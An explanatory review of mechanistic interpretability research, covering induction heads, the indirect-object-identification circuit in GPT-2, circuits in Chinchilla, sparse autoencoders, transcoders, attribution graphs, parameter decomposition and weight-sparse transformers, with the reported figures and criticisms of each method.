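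2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query at the final B that matches any position preceded by B. The only match is the position of C. The head attends there and copies C, which raises C's logit.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form this circuit, because without the first step the position of C would hold no information about B. The mechanism works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a memorised list of common phrases. GPT-2 seems to have a second version, in which the earlier head finds the previous B and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it.

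### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use, and this improvement is one meaning of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

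"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" first examined when induction heads form in 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, they formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss). One-layer models showed neither change. After this period, models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

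Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that a head's key could include the previous token, which meant an induction head needed only one layer instead of two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. They also removed individual heads from small models and found that, in those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence for these attention-only models is strong, because the researchers could also read the mechanism from the weights of such a model and saw no likely alternative to it.

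The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Induction heads and other useful circuits might also form in the same window of training, because that is when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. They did find heads in a 40-layer model that copy random sequences and also do more abstract matching, including one that attends to the matching word when the text repeats a sentence in another language. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role in in-context learning, but they don't show how much of it induction heads explain.

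Later ablations on larger models suggest that the answer depends on the definition of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used the more common meaning, few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows some worked examples of a task (ten in this case) and then a new question. The paper compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as giving a word's opposite, and can make a model perform it without examples.

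In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but mostly because some heads score highly as both induction and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues' measure in models that reuse layers or gain layers during training.

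Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to few-shot learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports evidence against a strong version of this idea. Models trained without the loss from tokens that induction could predict developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but they could still learn tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt.

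For tasks closer to copying, the causal evidence now covers somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences, and severely impaired one with 3 billion. But copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from a 70-million-parameter model lowered its copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can also combine evidence from longer and shorter matches if its attention is less sharply focused.

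### Choosing between two names

Induction heads are small components that many tasks might use. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs a whole task, from input to output. The task is to complete sentences containing two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with different names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

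A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. The main classes of heads act in the following order:

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
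| Duplicate-token and induction heads | The second "John" | The first "John", or the word after it | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Inhibition heads | The last word, "to" | The second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word, "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, and then tested the proposed roles. For instance, to check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed various names through each head's output weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

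The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. The position works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of data instead of the data itself. The induction heads help supply this position here instead of predicting the next word, so a head's role can differ between tasks.

Wang and colleagues also found two unexpected classes of heads. Negative name movers attend to names, as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's prediction, which would limit the loss when the prediction is wrong. Backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed, an effect called self-repair. Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads in the circuit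 and suspected that they come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, and C the circuit alone. To isolate C, they replace the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences with three unrelated names.

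Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. But a circuit can recover the full difference even if it contains only one of two redundant routes to the answer.

Completeness tests for missing routes by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

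This gap should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes the test if removing it clearly changes the result once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

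A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It left out the backup and negative heads, among others, and its performance was even closer to the model's, with a gap of only 0.1. But it was much less complete because, unlike the full model, it couldn't compensate for the loss of the name movers.

Even in their full account, Wang and colleagues did not explain why the inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

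### Retesting the circuit

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's errors, though Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these prompts without it.

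The model was still right in most cases, which the three-step procedure can't explain, since crossing out every repeated name leaves nothing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on such prompts and found that it did better than the whole model:

| Occurrences of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
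|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

They traced this to the test itself. Isolating the circuit cuts every path into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John", however often "Mary" occurs. In the whole model, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same heads and most of the same connections, so the original list of components held up better than the description of what they do.

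The faithfulness score of 87% also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated it with other reasonable methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, keeping the circuit's token positions, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the model. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average hides many cases in which the circuit and the model differ. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averaging over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only which name the model picks. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it.

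uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases among a million pairs of ordinary and corrupted prompts. The KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64, and many of the worst prompts involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Other parts of the model may become active in romantic contexts. The test was harsher than the original one because the corrupted prompts could also change the object and the place. On a similar test, the circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" did better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

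### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

All this work concerned a model with about 120 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions, which require a model to know the answer and give the matching letter. When it had to give the letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%. They studied only how the model finds the matching letter, using six topics on which it did well.

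Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the logit of the right answer's letter. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance. Among them are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

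Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information those queries and keys contain. They found that they could compress both to three dimensions without reducing the heads' effect on ordinary questions. The compressed keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron, the shape that puts four points equally far apart. The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, whatever its label. If so, the compressed heads should work just as well with other letters.

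Changing the punctuation between the options made little difference, as expected. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The dimensions therefore seem to represent partly an option's place in the list and partly its specific letter. Lieberum and colleagues found the heads in a large model fairly easily, but had more difficulty working out what they represent. They wrote out the heads' operation as pseudocode, but said that the variable names were only roughly right.

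### Reuse across tasks and models

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this was true of GPT-2 medium. They first found all the components of the IOI circuit in this larger model, with small differences. For example, the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and was the most important head in the circuit.

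They then studied a task in which the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as for IOI. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy a word from a list of candidates. In IOI the repeated word is a name the model should ignore, while in the colour task it identifies the object whose colour the model should copy.

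GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit, which is good evidence that the model can use this group of heads for more than one task.

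Circuits transfer less reliably when researchers search for them automatically. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG, which ranks connections by gradients, to find circuits for several versions of the same task, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They then tested whether a circuit found on one version stayed faithful on another. For IOI in three models, circuits stayed faithful in both directions for three of 21 pairs of versions, in one direction for 14, and in neither for four. This need not contradict Nainani and colleagues, because the same heads could take part in every version while the importance of their connections changes.

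Architecture may matter too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that destroying 80% of a model's performance on IOI required removing two to five heads in the Pythia models but only one in the Qwen2.5 models. In Qwen2.5, as in most recent models, groups of heads share keys and values. Venkatesh concludes that large modern models may be easier to study than researchers assume.

The evidence for that is weak. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and removing a head from that layer also ruins factual recall. The critical head may simply supply information that most later computation needs. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. The two model families also differ in their training data.

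### Scope, labour and automation

Researchers can now locate circuits in models with several billion parameters without tracing each connection by hand. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for distinguishing animate from inanimate things in four models. Each circuit is the smallest found that was at least 85% faithful. *GKnow* (2026) describes circuits for tasks involving gender in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built these circuits up in steps of 10,000 connections, which is less than 1% of such a model but far too many for a person to interpret one by one.

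The size of such a circuit depends heavily on how faithful it must be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an IOI circuit in an ordinary model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A highly faithful circuit may also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although circuits found on either task alone failed on the other. Most of its connections were also in one or both of the single-task circuits.

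The cases differ in what they explain and in how much of the work people had to do:

| Case | Task | Behaviour recovered | Human work | Found in other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Continuing repeated patterns | Almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models | Analysis of weights in small models, automatic scoring in others | Yes, widely |
| IOI circuit | 15 sentence templates | 87% of the logit difference, by one method | Heads traced and tested class by class | Yes, in GPT-2 medium |
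| Chinchilla | Picking the right letter, on six topics | Most of the accuracy, from the last components of the circuit | Heads sorted by attention pattern, then tested on altered prompts | Similar content gatherers in GPT-2 medium |
| Animacy circuits | Distinguishing animate from inanimate | At least 85%, by design | Automatic search, but people design the prompts | Searches succeeded in four models |

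The component with the simplest description also recurs most widely. The more detailed accounts hold for narrow sets of prompts, and automation has mainly reduced the work of finding the components. AI systems might take over some of the interpretation, but the IOI circuit is now a poor test of whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, recited most of the published version from memory. It also wrongly described the inhibition heads as directly lowering the logit of the repeated name. In Wang and colleagues' account, these heads change where the name movers attend.

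## Splitting activations into features and tracing them

The circuit studies of 2022 and 2023 dealt mostly with whole attention heads. Wang and colleagues, for example, left every MLP layer of GPT-2 small intact. Researchers need a smaller unit to look inside an MLP layer. Neurons are the obvious choice, but they often respond to unrelated inputs. The superposition hypothesis suggested looking for directions instead. If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, and only a few are active on any input, a large enough sample of activations should reveal the directions. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on the same mathematical problem, called sparse dictionary learning, since the 1990s. The usual tool for it in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

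### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations, one for each entry in a learned dictionary. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the active features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, wᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and bias that the encoder uses to detect it, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training minimises the average of

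L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The number of active features would be a more natural penalty, but a tiny change in the weights almost never changes that number, so gradient descent couldn't use it to adjust them. The directions must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

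Suppose x is (3, 4), the biases are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Then x can be written exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first decomposition and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

It would settle slightly below 5, however, because lowering the activation to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. This bias towards low activations is called shrinkage, and several later designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for instance, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other purposes.

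The loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how later layers use it, so researchers have to check both after training.

### Features in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made these checks on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In a model this small, a feature affects the logits almost linearly, so its effect is easy to determine. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mainly studied one with 4,096.

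One of these features responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues also tried steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced text that fitted their interpretation of the feature. No neuron matched the feature; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the feature's direction.

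Bricken and colleagues had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To judge typical features, one of them rated the interpretability of randomly selected features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. They also had Anthropic's model Claude describe each unit and then use the description to predict which tokens the unit would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

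These ratings left out the 460 features, out of 4,096, that were never or almost never active. More importantly, they describe individual features, not how much of the layer the features capture together. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Neither figure measures how much of the layer is understood, because some of the contributing features have no clear interpretation. Bricken and colleagues expected each further gain to require more features than the last.

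### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling as its medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens:

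| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Some features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. Nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages. Templeton and colleagues also intervened on features and reported that the features could cause abstract behaviour as well as respond to it.

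To measure how specific the features were, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples for each of four features, chosen because their interpretations were simple. It rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the proposed meanings and the weak ones as less so. The researchers found it much harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present.

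Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may have left up to 35% of the variance at this one layer unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but they warned against concluding much from this. A model needs to represent lies to understand a novel, so a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

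### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

Existing features break up in a larger dictionary. If a dictionary listed the features that a network really uses, a larger one would add missing features and leave the others unchanged. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in the next size up. Another dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

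Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has a fixed set of fine-grained features and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of them. If they are right, splitting is harmless, because a larger dictionary only shows more detail. But features could also split if no such set existed. An SAE with enough entries could assign one to every training example, and its reconstruction would be excellent. The number of features in a dictionary therefore doesn't measure how many features the network has.

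Feature absorption is a related defect that makes features misleading as detectors. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the rest of what it knows about "short" as (0, 1), so that the word's activation is (3, 4). An SAE with two separate features incurs a penalty of 0.7, while one with a combined feature for "short" incurs 0.5. The sparsity penalty therefore favors leaving the general feature inactive, even though the network uses both directions. Anyone who used the general feature to monitor a concept would miss such cases without warning. Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the concept and looking for inputs on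 which the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

Dictionaries also depend on chance. Two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starting weights often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a great deal. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for example, had a close match (correlation 0.91) in a dictionary for a second model they had trained from a different starting point.

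Classical theory gives a reason for this instability. A sparse decomposition is unique if the directions in the dictionary overlap only slightly. If they overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models. They recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. This is a much weaker claim than having found the network's own variables, although a feature that passes an intervention test can still be useful evidence about a particular behaviour.

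### From features to computation

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the results of a layer's computation. An SAE feature after an MLP layer usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so tracing it back to earlier features is impractical. Patching can show which earlier features mattered on one input. But if a feature for Polish surnames mattered there, patching doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect.

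A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer instead of rewriting its activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained wide layers with sparse activations to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input x:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and the fᵢ are its feature activations. As in an SAE, each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in the layer's input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t at the same token is then

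contribution = f_s × (d_s · w_t)

The earlier feature's activation f_s depends on the input, but the dot product of its decoder vector d_s and the later feature's encoder vector w_t is a weight that is the same for every input. If the weight is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 1.5 to the later one.

Because the weights are fixed, researchers can study a feature without looking at text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The top five included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames. Transcoder features did not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

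### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues extended this method to whole prompts using cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, so a feature that stays relevant over ten layers appears once in a diagram instead of ten times. The transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

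An attribution graph takes five steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and freeze its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps at the values they took. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer. The result, called the local replacement model, now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
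3. Calculate the direct influence of every active feature on every later feature and on the output. With the attention patterns frozen, each influence is again an activation multiplied by a weight. A feature's total input is just the sum of the influences on it.
4. Prune the graph. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes but only 20% of the explained behaviour.
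5. Change some of the features in the original model and check that later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, even if the transcoder is poor. Agreement on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented organisation. The 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as an A in the middle. These activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. If this account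 is right, suppressing the features for "Analytics" should weaken the ones that promote a middle A.

Across their prompts, such interventions generally had the predicted kind of effect, with some exceptions. The transcoder is a much poorer substitute for the model when nothing corrects its errors. Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original's next-token prediction on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues point out that the test covered a small model and does little to show how well the transcoder performs on unfamiliar kinds of text.

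The biggest gap is that a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting where the heads attend. For some behaviours, this omits the main step. An induction head, for example, searches for an earlier copy of the current token, and this search happens entirely in the attention pattern that the method freezes. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens, which simplified the graphs.

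The error terms are another gap because they have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The fixed weights between features should in principle describe all prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret because they contain so much interference. They still used these weights to explain how the model adds small numbers.

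The method has a high initial cost, since a cross-layer transcoder needs separate decoder weights for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. For a model with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and e × d features per layer, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

N = (ed²/2)(L² + 3L)

Doubling the number of layers in a model almost quadruples the transcoder's size. Training one for Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters takes an estimated 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Once trained, the transcoder can produce graphs for any number of prompts.

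### Splitting the weights instead

All these methods approximate the network with another one that has a different structure. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the reasoning behind an alternative, parameter decomposition: if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers might look for them there. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that as few as possible are needed for any one input.

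The first version treated each component as a full set of weights, which takes a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in its input and adds that amount of u to its output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach further and applied it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training tests these estimates by scaling the supposedly unneeded pieces to anything between zero and full strength. Some combinations of strengths are random, and others come from a search for the one that damages the output most.

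Testing many combinations is much stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. If two pieces cancel, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so testing combinations counts both as needed. It also discourages feature splitting. Suppose the decomposition divided one mechanism into ten specialised pieces and marked only one as needed on each input. Some tests would switch on the other nine too, and the output would be far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

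In the main decomposition, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The loss shows how much of the model they captured. The last column of this table gives the point in the original model's training at which it had reached the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
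| Unneeded pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last two rows look bad, but few researchers report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues could find only one comparison. An SAE with 16 million features reduced GPT-4 to an equivalent of 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer. Their own method replaced every weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers, though in a far smaller model. The pieces balanced sparsity and loss better than transcoders for the same model when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives were matched.

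The clearest gain is in attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to break down. In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece in the query weights and one in the key weights, each spread across several heads, that together make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other query pieces had little effect. One head in that layer looks like a standard previous-token head. The evidence suggests that it performs only part of a computation shared with other heads, so a circuit diagram made of whole heads would put the boundaries in the wrong places.

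The strict test also shows that some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces completely change what the model does. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not withstand every combination, because the harmful ones are extremely rare and researchers are unlikely to try them. This is reasonable, but they also doubt the faithfulness of circuits from earlier pruning methods because those would probably fail this kind of test, and their own decomposition passes only a mild form of it. They have not yet shown that the method works on larger models.

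### Training networks that are easier to read

A network with simpler connections might not need decomposing. Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar before they turned to SAEs, by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. Many neurons remained polysemantic, because a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss than a neuron that responds to one, even without superposition. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

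In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the model's connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

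They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

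One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token of the string attends to the opening mark.
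3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including these nine. Gao and colleagues therefore thought it might be possible to find the circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task. They were less hopeful about their other circuits. One determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Its components have 283 outside connections, and the parts that the simplified account omits have another 1,217.

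The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is only indirect evidence that they may use a similar method.

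Each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. The bigger drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making the models wider improved the tradeoff between ability and circuit size, but the team had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

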